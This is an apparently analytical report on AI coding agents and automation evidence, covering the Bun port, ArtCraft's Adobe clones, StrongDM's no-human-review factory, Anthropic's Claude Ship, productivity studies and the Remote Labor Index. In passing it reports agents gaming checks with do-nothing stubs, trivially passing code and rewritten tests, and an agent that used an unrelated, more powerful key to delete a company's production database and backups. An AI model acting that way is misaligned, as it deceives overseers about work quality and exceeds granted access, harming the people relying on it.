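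In early October Thomas promised to match all of Adobe's core features within a month. A thirteenth application followed, and Root.cz's *Proč platit Adobe, máme AI* reported a new version almost every three days. In November, The Week's *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* still described the tools as in development. By 17 November the backlog of problem reports and proposed changes was growing, according to finanzen.at's *Nach den Adobe-Klonen* (2026), and ArtCraft had introduced another AI tool, AutoCraft, to work through it.

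A growing backlog could reflect popularity as much as poor quality. Either way, even when coding is faster, someone still has to decide which complaints matter and which of the volunteers' changes to accept.

The suite's legal position is also unclear. Thomas calls it a clean-room reimplementation, meaning its makers worked without access to Adobe's code. Mint reports that the photography site PetaPixel disputed the term and that one of ArtCraft's founders described the process as reverse-engineering.

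### Machine-checkable specifications

A specification states what a program must do, and it is machine-checkable if a computer can decide whether the program does it. Bun's tests came close to a complete machine-checkable specification, and the old program filled many of the gaps, since an agent unsure how a command should behave could read the Zig code. This made errors easy to find, because rerunning the compiler showed which fixes had failed and the tests caught many of the remaining mistakes.

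The empty stubs show what happens when the check is too weak. The agents had a target that a computer could verify, and they met it with code that did nothing. The test suite would have exposed the stubs eventually, but it missed the filename limit, presumably because no test used enough filenames.

Craft's agents had neither Adobe's source code nor its internal tests. The Craft suite has 30,928 test functions of its own, but any that agents wrote probably reflect the agents' misunderstandings of Photoshop.

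Files are the main exception, because Photoshop's own files provide an outside standard. ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* page claims that the application can open and save 134 of 135 real test files without changing a byte. A computer can check that in seconds, although a program that copied the files without interpreting them would also pass. A test for whether sharpening looks harsh is much harder to write, and Creative Bloq needed a photographer to notice the problem.

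The specification probably explains only part of the gap. Sumner knew Bun intimately, had ported a large piece of software before and supervised a single program for most of the 11 days. Thomas took on twelve programs at once, some of them imitations of products developed over decades. The models are unlikely to explain the gap, since Craft used the newer one.

Craft also had an easier job than the makers of an original product, because most of what an image editor should do can be learned from Photoshop. For something like the air-quality monitor, somebody would have to decide how accurate it must be and which features customers will pay for, and there would be no older version to compare it with.

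### Who did the planning

The Bun port was mostly AL3 work with pieces of AL4. Sumner set the goal, chose the strategy, ordered the stages and authorised the merge. Agents did some planning within the stages. For example, when parts of the program had circular dependencies, they worked out where the code should go, wrote down a plan and carried it out. But the existing program already divided most of the work into files to translate, errors to fix and tests to pass. The port is strong evidence that agents can carry out an expert's plan at a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that they could have drawn up that plan themselves.

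The Craft instructions give agents far more freedom to plan, but they don't show whether the agents can plan on their own or how often Thomas or the volunteers stepped in. The co-author credits don't show who planned the changes either. People also made the largest product decisions, including which programs to imitate and how closely.

### Why lines and commits mislead

Sumner's commit record shows that line and commit counts can both be poor measures of progress. On 4 May alone, agents added nearly 800,000 lines, about as many as the finished port contains, in fewer than 1% of the project's commits. Sumner said of the first draft, "Absolutely none of it worked yet."

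The counts are no better at telling which Craft application is closest to finished. Malo and colleagues collected these figures for five of the twelve, among others:

| Application | Imitates | Lines of code | Commits | Readiness, by the project's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | 371,000 | 2,201 | 62% |
| WordCraft | Word | 155,000 | 302 | 60% |
| DeckCraft | PowerPoint | 111,000 | 62 | 55% |
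| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | 443,000 | 1,616 | 45% |
| CADCraft | AutoCAD | 146,000 | 356 | 38% |

PhotoCraft has the most code of the twelve applications but a below-average readiness rating. Readiness has a correlation of about 0.2 with lines of code and 0.4 with commits, and with so few applications neither is distinguishable from zero. The number of commits also depends on how people bundle their work. For example, DeckCraft has about 1,800 lines per commit and VectorCraft about 170.

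The readiness ratings are at least meant to measure the right thing, but they are the developers' own guesses, and a 50% rating doesn't mean that half the work is done. The remaining work includes colour accuracy, plug-ins and stability, which could easily take more than another 12 days.

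## StrongDM and Claude Ship: testing and merging code that no person has read

Jarred Sumner couldn't read all of the new Bun, but he read many of its files before merging it. A team at StrongDM, whose software controls which employees can reach a company's servers and databases, forbids people from reading code and relies instead on tests that its coding agents can't see. Anthropic now sells agents that can approve some changes without a person. It uses many layers of automated checks and still sends riskier changes to people.

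### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with his colleagues Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. Instead, people write a specification and a set of scenarios, which are stories about somebody using the software from beginning to end. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a database over Slack, get a manager's approval and lose the access eight hours later. Agents write the code, run it through the scenarios and revise it until the results are good enough.

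The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. Code that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test without doing anything useful, like the empty stubs in the Bun port. Agents can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if both are in the same codebase. The team therefore keeps many scenarios outside the codebase, as a teacher keeps exam questions away from students.

An AI model judges the results. The team's main measure, which it calls satisfaction, is the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This measure suits software whose behaviour varies from run to run, but an average can hide a serious fault. For example, if 970 of 1,000 runs succeed, the score is 97% even if the other 30 all let a former employee keep her access.

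Hidden scenarios also offer less protection the more often the team uses them. Each time agents revise the code after a poor score, they learn something about the scenarios, even if they never see the text. After enough rounds, the code may fit those scenarios better than real users' needs. Keeping a few scenarios for a single check before release would help.

The software has to work with outside services such as Okta, which handles employee logins. Thousands of tests an hour would exceed those services' usage limits, and some tests would be dangerous to run on a live system. So agents built working imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google products. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes how they did this from the services' public documentation. Taylor's main trick was to require each imitation to work with the popular code libraries that other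 programs already use to connect to the real service.

One commenter on Hacker News' *Software factories and the agentic moment* objected that the imitations only move the problem, because a mistake in an imitation makes the test results wrong too.

### What the factory costs and how good its software is

McCarthy writes that a team has room for improvement if it spent less than $1,000 per engineer on AI models that day. This is a benchmark and may not match what StrongDM spends. At 20 working days a month, $1,000 a day comes to $240,000 a year for each engineer and $720,000 for a team of three. Willison found the method far less interesting at that price. But by October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than twice the benchmark amount, so it no longer looks extreme for a rich company.

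The quality of the software is harder to judge. Willison visited in October 2025, when the team was three months old, and saw working demonstrations of the imitated services and of simulated users testing against them. The team has since published CXDB, a store for agents' conversation histories with about 32,000 lines of code. It also released its coding agent, Attractor, as three specification files and no code, for readers to give to their own agents. Commenters on Hacker News complained that the team had squashed CXDB's development history, which hides how the agents developed the code, and had offered no quantitative evaluation. Three people evidently built a lot this way, but without a defect rate or a comparison with reviewed code, outsiders can't tell how secure the software is.

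Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* treats the factory as a way of shipping production security software, which probably overstates how far StrongDM had gone. Willison wrote in February, in a discussion copied on the site frontpage, that the AI team had worked this way for six months but that the company didn't yet build its core product like this. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March (Ordman 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Willison had heard that the deal was about the core business, so it is weak evidence of the factory's value.

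People also still do much of the planning. StrongDM says agents run from end to end "once the work is fully specified". Specifying an access tool means working out every situation it must handle, which is a large part of designing it.

### How a change passes through Claude Ship

Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November 2026, according to Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*. Claude Ship has three agents, two of them still in beta, and grew out of how the Claude Code team handles its own code changes.

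Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes one small fix at Anthropic. A page of documentation had confused a customer about which usage data an administrator's key could retrieve. A product manager asked Claude whether a fix was already under way, and Claude opened a pull request to correct the page. An agent called Code Review found no blocking issues, and a documentation reviewer signed off. The change then passed Claude Approvals, the agent that applies the team's approval policy, and was in the shared code that evening.

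If the change had failed a test or conflicted with another change, the third agent, PR Steward, could have repaired it. After each repair, PR Steward posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. It can't approve or merge anything.

A customer's team writes its own approval policy in a file stored with the code. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others, and GitHub can then merge an approved change automatically. Spargo adds that a team can choose whether the author of a change counts as one of its human approvers. Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode, in which Claude reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. GitHub's own agent can also approve changes, and *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes how administrators can limit its approvals to particular file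 paths.

### What can merge without a person at Anthropic

Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a detailed summary of an October engineering report. In that report, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) writes that the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo) or incidents.

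Before anyone else looks at a change, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the code without seeing the first agent's work. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows. Any open finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or gives a reason for leaving it.

An automated classifier also assigns each change to a risk tier, which determines how many people must approve it:

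| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that are switched off by default | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

A second classifier can call for a person even when the tier doesn't, and changes to certain parts of the code always need one.

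InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than 50 rounds of automated review overnight. It also reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how thoroughly Claude checked the new code.

### What the internal results mean

Between June and September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, and the share of those changes it reverted fell by more than 40%.

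The total number of reverts may still have risen, even if the share of changes reverted fell. For example, if the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5%, it undid 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it undid 60.

The revert rate also misses some failures, because the team can switch off a broken feature or release a correction without reverting anything. And the rate could fall just because agents split the same work into smaller changes. Anthropic sensibly tracks its incident rate as well, since bad code can cause damage long before anyone reverts it.

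One person approved each ordinary product change and two people approved each of the riskiest, so these results are weak evidence about what would happen if Claude approved everything. Revert and incident rates for each risk tier would be more informative, especially if the team let Claude approve a random sample of medium-risk changes and compared them with the rest.

The same caution applies to a two-week project in August that made the Claude website and desktop app about three times faster. Claude found the bottlenecks and wrote the fixes, and engineers merged over 3,000 changes. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports the team's claim that none of the changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. People set the goals and approved every change, although they can hardly have spent long on each one.

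Human review is also imperfect. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* mentions that half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. A strict automated process could well be safer than approval by a tired reviewer.

### Agents that offer work unasked

StrongDM's agents start from a specification and Claude Ship from a proposed change, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is trying to let agents start earlier. TechCentral.ie, citing a WeChat post by the DeepSeek team, reports that DeepSeek's open-source prototype, Super-Agent, follows developers' conversations and proposes solutions to programming problems without being asked.

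An agent like this would take over a little of the goal-setting, because it would notice problems as well as solve them. The product manager at Anthropic had a similar experience when she asked about a fix and received one. But the only evidence for Super-Agent is a company's description of a prototype. Developers would also need to know how many of its suggestions are useful, because an agent that interrupts every conversation with plausible fixes that don't help would create more review work than it saved.

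### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

Stanford Law School's main objection to the factory is that its AI programmers and AI judges may share blind spots. Tests are useful partly because the person who writes them makes different assumptions from the person who wrote the code, and that difference shrinks when one model does both jobs.

This matters a great deal for a process that depends on repeated review. Suppose a model can never recognise 10% of its own bugs and catches half of the others in each round. After $n$ rounds, the share of bugs that remain is

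$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^n$$

One round leaves 55% of the bugs and five rounds leave about 13%. Fifty rounds leave 10%, so nearly all the benefit comes early. A different model that recognised half of the stubborn bugs could bring the remainder down to 5%. (The numbers are invented, but the floor exists whenever there are bugs the reviewer can't see.)

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. That rate is alarming, but it doesn't show how much using a different model helped. Another pass by Claude might have found many of the same bugs, and paddo may have requested second reviews mainly for difficult changes. Having Claude review the same 51 changes again would have separated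 the effect of a different model from the effect of a second review.

Fresh instances of the same model can catch some serious mistakes. In Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline*, a developer describes how one instance wrote code that would have let any user write to any chat by changing an ID in a request, and another instance caught the flaw. The developer still had to make or request 32 corrections across 17 pull requests, and usually found something missing from plans that the agents had approved.

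So the risk is real, but that doesn't show that self-review is useless. Adding a second company's model seems like an easy precaution, and Claude Ship allows it, since PR Steward can respond to comments from other review tools. It wouldn't catch mistakes that both models make, such as misunderstanding what the customer wanted.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to merge

Maintainers, the people responsible for a program over the long term, often reject code that works. In 2025 METR gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR found none of it ready to merge without changes. Some of it lacked adequate tests or documentation, and some was poorly written.

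In a larger comparison in 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. To adjust for how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them judge human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

Those rejection rates probably don't apply to current agents. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and they weren't given a chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, which is all PR Steward does. The comparisons still show why a passing test suite is a weaker standard than a maintainer's approval.

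One Hacker News commenter reports that the less he inspects his code, the more tangled it becomes and the more it costs to have agents add to it. StrongDM's team could argue that untidy code doesn't matter if no person will ever read it, but that would be true only if agents could work as easily in a messy codebase as in a clean one.

### Staged release, rollback and stricter rules

Anthropic's main reply to these worries is that a mistake needn't reach many users or last long. Before a change is merged, automated checks run again on the newest version of the code, in case two changes that work separately break something together. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, then to customers who choose early updates, and then to everyone else. Many features have a flag, a switch that turns them off without a new release. In the August project, engineers added nearly 200 flags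 and removed more than half of them by the end.

Staged release works well for failures that people notice and can reverse. If a button stops working, a few employees will notice and someone will switch the change off. But if an error in access software gives a contractor too many permissions, it might go unnoticed through every stage of release, and a rollback wouldn't recover data the contractor had already copied. Staged release is therefore an unusually weak safeguard for the kind of software StrongDM's factory is meant to build.

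Coding agents can also do damage through actions that never go through code review. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found a more powerful key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live data and the backups, so PocketOS couldn't simply roll back. The hosting company later recovered the data. A key without permission to delete anything, or a backup stored elsewhere, would have protected the company better than code review.

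Stricter rules for risky changes help only if those changes are recognised as risky. If a classifier wrongly labels a change as low-risk, the change can merge without another person seeing it. A classifier that runs on Claude may also share the weakness that led Claude to write the bug. Rules based on file paths are cruder but don't depend on a model's judgement. According to ITPro, Anthropic warns that Claude Approvals "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

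Anthropic's engineers also have a rule about who answers for those misses: "You land it, you own it." A change's author and a colleague on call watch for problems after release. But according to InfoQ, the team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of Claude Code. An engineer responsible for a failure in code she has never read will probably have to ask Claude what went wrong.

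## From more code to more products: 802 developers and the software market

StrongDM and Anthropic designed their own ways of working and chose which results to publish. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a more ordinary company, a mid-sized maker of customer-support software whose management told engineers to double their output with AI. The engineers eventually did so, measured in pull requests, but data on releases and app stores suggest that much of the gain does not reach customers.

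### An order to double output

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code, and put no limit on their use. The technology chief and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

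In the first four months of 2025, before the order, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Spending on Claude Code reached only $856 per developer that month, or about $19 per pull request. By comparison, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents in a single day in October.

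Developers could have met the target by splitting each change into several small ones, but they don't seem to have done so. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. (Agents may write wordier code than people, so longer pull requests don't prove that each one achieved more.)

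### How much of the increase came from AI

Output might have risen without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she first used an AI tool, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If her pull requests rose from 20 to 26 while theirs rose from 20 to 22, the estimated gain from AI would be 18% (1.3 / 1.1 ≈ 1.18) instead of 30%.

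By this method, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a company-wide rise. Better models, pressure from management or something else could have caused that rise, but the method can't isolate the cause.

Even the 46% is uncertain. Two stricter methods compare each developer only with people who had not yet started using AI. They put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But some of that comparison group was in fact using AI, which would make both estimates too low. About a third of the 113 developers who never appear in the tools' usage logs had submitted AI-labelled work.

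Adoption also raised output more in newer repositories, by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain why early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in METR's randomised trial, where they worked on projects they already knew. He and colleagues add that a short study would miss gains that take months to build up.

METR's trial is better evidence of AI's effect than a comparison of people who chose when to adopt it, but the tools it tested are now several generations old. In its November 2026 assessment, METR credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which contrasts with the trial's result. METR was judging how fast models improve, not repeating the trial, so the assessment doesn't show how much faster the same developers would be today.

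### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's pull requests more than tripled, partly because it had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

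The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people still commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person besides the author reviewed rose about ninefold.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But that means the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%, a noticeable amount of wasted work. The share of reverts did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Slower damage could have gone undetected, because He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and people who barely look at code have fewer chances to notice what is wrong with it.

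Such a large fall in human review may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

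He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was keen on AI, had many new repositories and gave staff unlimited use of the tools. That seems right for other companies using the same tools, but later models could exceed the bound, since the data end in April 2026.

### From commits to releases

The data didn't include the company's release records, so the doubling could have produced twice as many useful features or many that nobody wanted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later stages. It separates three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which work while the developer supervises; and "async" agents, which work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

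Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year would have included some whose AI use went undetected. Both developers also had to be active on the matching date, since people often try a new tool when they are busy anyway. The researchers then compared the pairs 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

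The researchers ran the same comparison for two products without AI to see how much of the effect came from developers being busy. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, had an effect of 23%, though Docker itself may have caused some of that. Busyness therefore can't explain most of the gain from agents.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Sum, rounded |
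|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

The headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases should be read with care. The 180% is the sum of three effects from different groups of people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. It is also an average of individual percentages, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 60. For the most active quarter of developers, the sum is about 90%.

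The release figure covers a much smaller group, because it leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, including people who shipped their first program thanks to an agent. Both problems probably exaggerate the drop from commits to releases. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since Demirer and colleagues find the same decline among developers at different levels of activity.

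### Why so little gets through

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the new stage, such as deciding which changes belong together or preparing a release. If the earlier output grows by a factor $A$ and the effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

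Here $\theta$ is the weight of the earlier output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of that output makes up for a shortage of effort. When $\sigma$ is zero, more output can't make up for the shortage at all, and when $\sigma$ is above one, it does so easily. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta$ = 0.75 and $\sigma$ = 0.25, so $\rho$ = −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once to that figure gives a factor of 1.54 for files, and applying it five times gives 1.09 for releases. The measured factors were 1.51 and 1.10. With the same values, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, compared with the 9.1% the model gives for autocomplete. Writing code still faster would therefore add almost nothing, and agents could raise releases by 20% only by also helping with the later stages.

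This resembles Amdahl's law, except that the gain must pass through several human stages in turn. The fit is rough, with two parameters chosen to match five numbers. It also holds human effort fixed, although in practice a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time on releases.

### More apps, but no more use

The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, and Google's app store recovered modestly from a long decline. Yet the total use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. (Demirer and colleagues measure use by ratings for Apple's store and by downloads for the others.)

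They also argue that the new apps aren't serving small audiences better, because the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps reaching ten ratings can rise even as their share falls. The share fell from 21% to 14%, so the number still rises if the total grows by more than half, and by April 2026 the total had at least doubled. A few more apps are probably finding small audiences, along with many that find none.

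Malo and colleagues see a similar surge in packages, the ready-made components that programmers share. Between December 2022 and January 2025, the number of new packages grew by 1% a year on Python's main registry and 19% on Rust's. After coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth rose to 23% for Python and 123% for Rust. Spam and changes in the registries' rules could explain some of this, and the date that best fits the start of the acceleration differs between registries.

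Spending shows no such break. In the US national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that organisations build in-house fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the accounts value in-house software by what developers are paid, so measured investment can fall even when agents make building easier. If ten developers used agents to build twice as many internal tools, measured investment wouldn't change, and if the company then needed only five developers, it would fall.

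The other market series also leave out private tools. A small program that an agent writes for one department may never appear on GitHub or in an app store. Surveys can at least cover such tools. Among 13,338 developers who said they build software in-house, 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team, which may not have replaced anything.

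### Task chaining

Delegation may advance in jumps rather than steadily. In 2026, Demirer, the economist John Horton and their co-authors set out a theory of task chaining. When a person hands an AI system several neighbouring steps together, she no longer has to check the work between them, so delegating them all can be worthwhile even if delegating any single step isn't.

Suppose a job has four steps that each take a worker 30 minutes, or two hours in all. Explaining work to an agent and checking the result takes her 40 minutes, whether she delegates one step or all four. She should never delegate a single step, even to a perfect agent, because she could do it herself in 30 minutes. Suppose she delegates all four. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any failure means she must spend the 40 minutes again, her expected time is $40/p^4$ minutes.

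At $p$ = 0.75 that comes to 126 minutes, so she should do the job herself. At $p$ = 0.77 it is 114 minutes, so she should hand over everything, and no shorter chain would save her more time. An improvement of two percentage points takes her from delegating nothing to delegating the entire job. (The numbers are invented. If checking all four steps took 80 minutes, the agent would need to get each step right 90% of the time instead of 76%.)

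Fewer checks also make a poor final check more dangerous. At $p$ = 0.8, the agent fails in 59% of its attempts. A person who catches every failure spends 98 minutes per job on average. If she misses a fifth of them, she spends only 76 minutes, but 22% of the jobs she accepts are faulty. Anyone counting finished jobs would mistake her careless checking for a productivity gain, which is a good reason to worry about the approvals without comments.

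### A lasting limit or a delay?

Some of the gap between code and products is surely delay. Releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, as expected if software takes time to finish. Newer tools also help at later stages, and async agents raised pull requests by more than twice as much as commits. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. The company that He and colleagues studied took this approach to review, though it also accepted much less human scrutiny.

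How long the delay lasts depends on what drives the gains. At that company the gain grew as developers used the tools more, which suggests that every new adopter needs months of practice. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits levelled off and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users, whose model didn't change, saw no such rise. If they are right, companies that start late could catch up quickly. But He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, because their developers' use of AI climbed as the models improved.

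The gap between releases and use could last longer. Agents that test and polish their work could fix the problem if people ignore new apps because the apps are bad, but better agents won't help much if people already have enough apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is true. Internal tools may be an exception, because a department that builds one for itself already has users for it.

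## The Remote Labor Index and the MIT worker evaluations: whole projects and single tasks

Most paid remote work has no automated tests, so a client who commissions a logo, a floor plan or a market report has to decide whether the result is acceptable. Two large studies measured how often AI does such work well enough, and their results for late 2025 seem to conflict. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects, while in the MIT worker evaluations, leading models gave usable answers to about 70% of written tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

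### Where the freelance projects came from

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents mostly on work that clients had already paid people to do. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of the 550 samples and added a few dozen projects from other sources, for a total of 240.

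The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also leaves out back-end programming, which is among the work agents do best, because the review platform couldn't easily display such work.

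Each agent received the brief, the client's files and a list of file formats that the evaluators could open. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief, and the researchers asked the freelancer for clarifications or missing files when necessary, so the instructions are probably more complete than a client's first message.

### How evaluators judged the work

Three people compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, it had to satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

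The evaluators took 11 minutes per project on average and agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Agreement this high is expected when almost every project fails, since two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, so the final results probably include few false acceptances. The audit couldn't catch good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

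### From 6 projects to 99

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total.

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

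Much of this rise came from one model, Fable 5.2. Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, but Fable 5.2 scored more than twice that.

The testers also improved the set-up, so better models account for only part of the increase. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. By July it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, which helped because the first agent was often too optimistic about its own work.

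Even with a 41% success rate, an agent isn't the cheaper choice for every job. Suppose an attempt costs $150, and the client hires a freelancer if it fails. On a $200 project, trying the agent first costs $268 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer straight away. On a $600 project, it costs about $500 and saves money. The $150 is a cap, so typical attempts probably cost less, but somebody also has to check the result. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if clients knew in advance which projects an agent could do.

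### Why projects fail

In roughly 400 evaluations at launch, poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 45.6% of deliverables. Incomplete work affected 35.7%, corrupted files 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house that changed between views, 14.8%. A deliverable could have several of these problems. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

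These percentages describe agents from 2025, and the mix has probably changed. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects are still those with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as building drawings.

One such project asks for a bathroom redesign. The client supplies twelve files containing a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom. The brief leaves the method to the agent. A sensible approach would be to settle the measurements first, then build a 3D model from them and produce the pictures from that model, so that the pictures match the floor plan.

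GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it and not found the problem until the builder asked for measurements. Fable 5 did better than the other two AI systems tested in July, with a more accurate plan and a more detailed 3D model, but a client still wouldn't have accepted its work.

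### Why an AI judge passed too much

An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch the fake, and AI judges do this badly. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that could open both deliverables in real applications, and tuned it until its overall pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human evaluators passed 8.3%.

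So even if the judge passed every good deliverable from GPT-5.5, about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 deliverables it passed were unacceptable. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But a business that wanted to run commissions without people would need to know whether each deliverable, such as a floor plan, was good enough to send.

### The MIT evaluations

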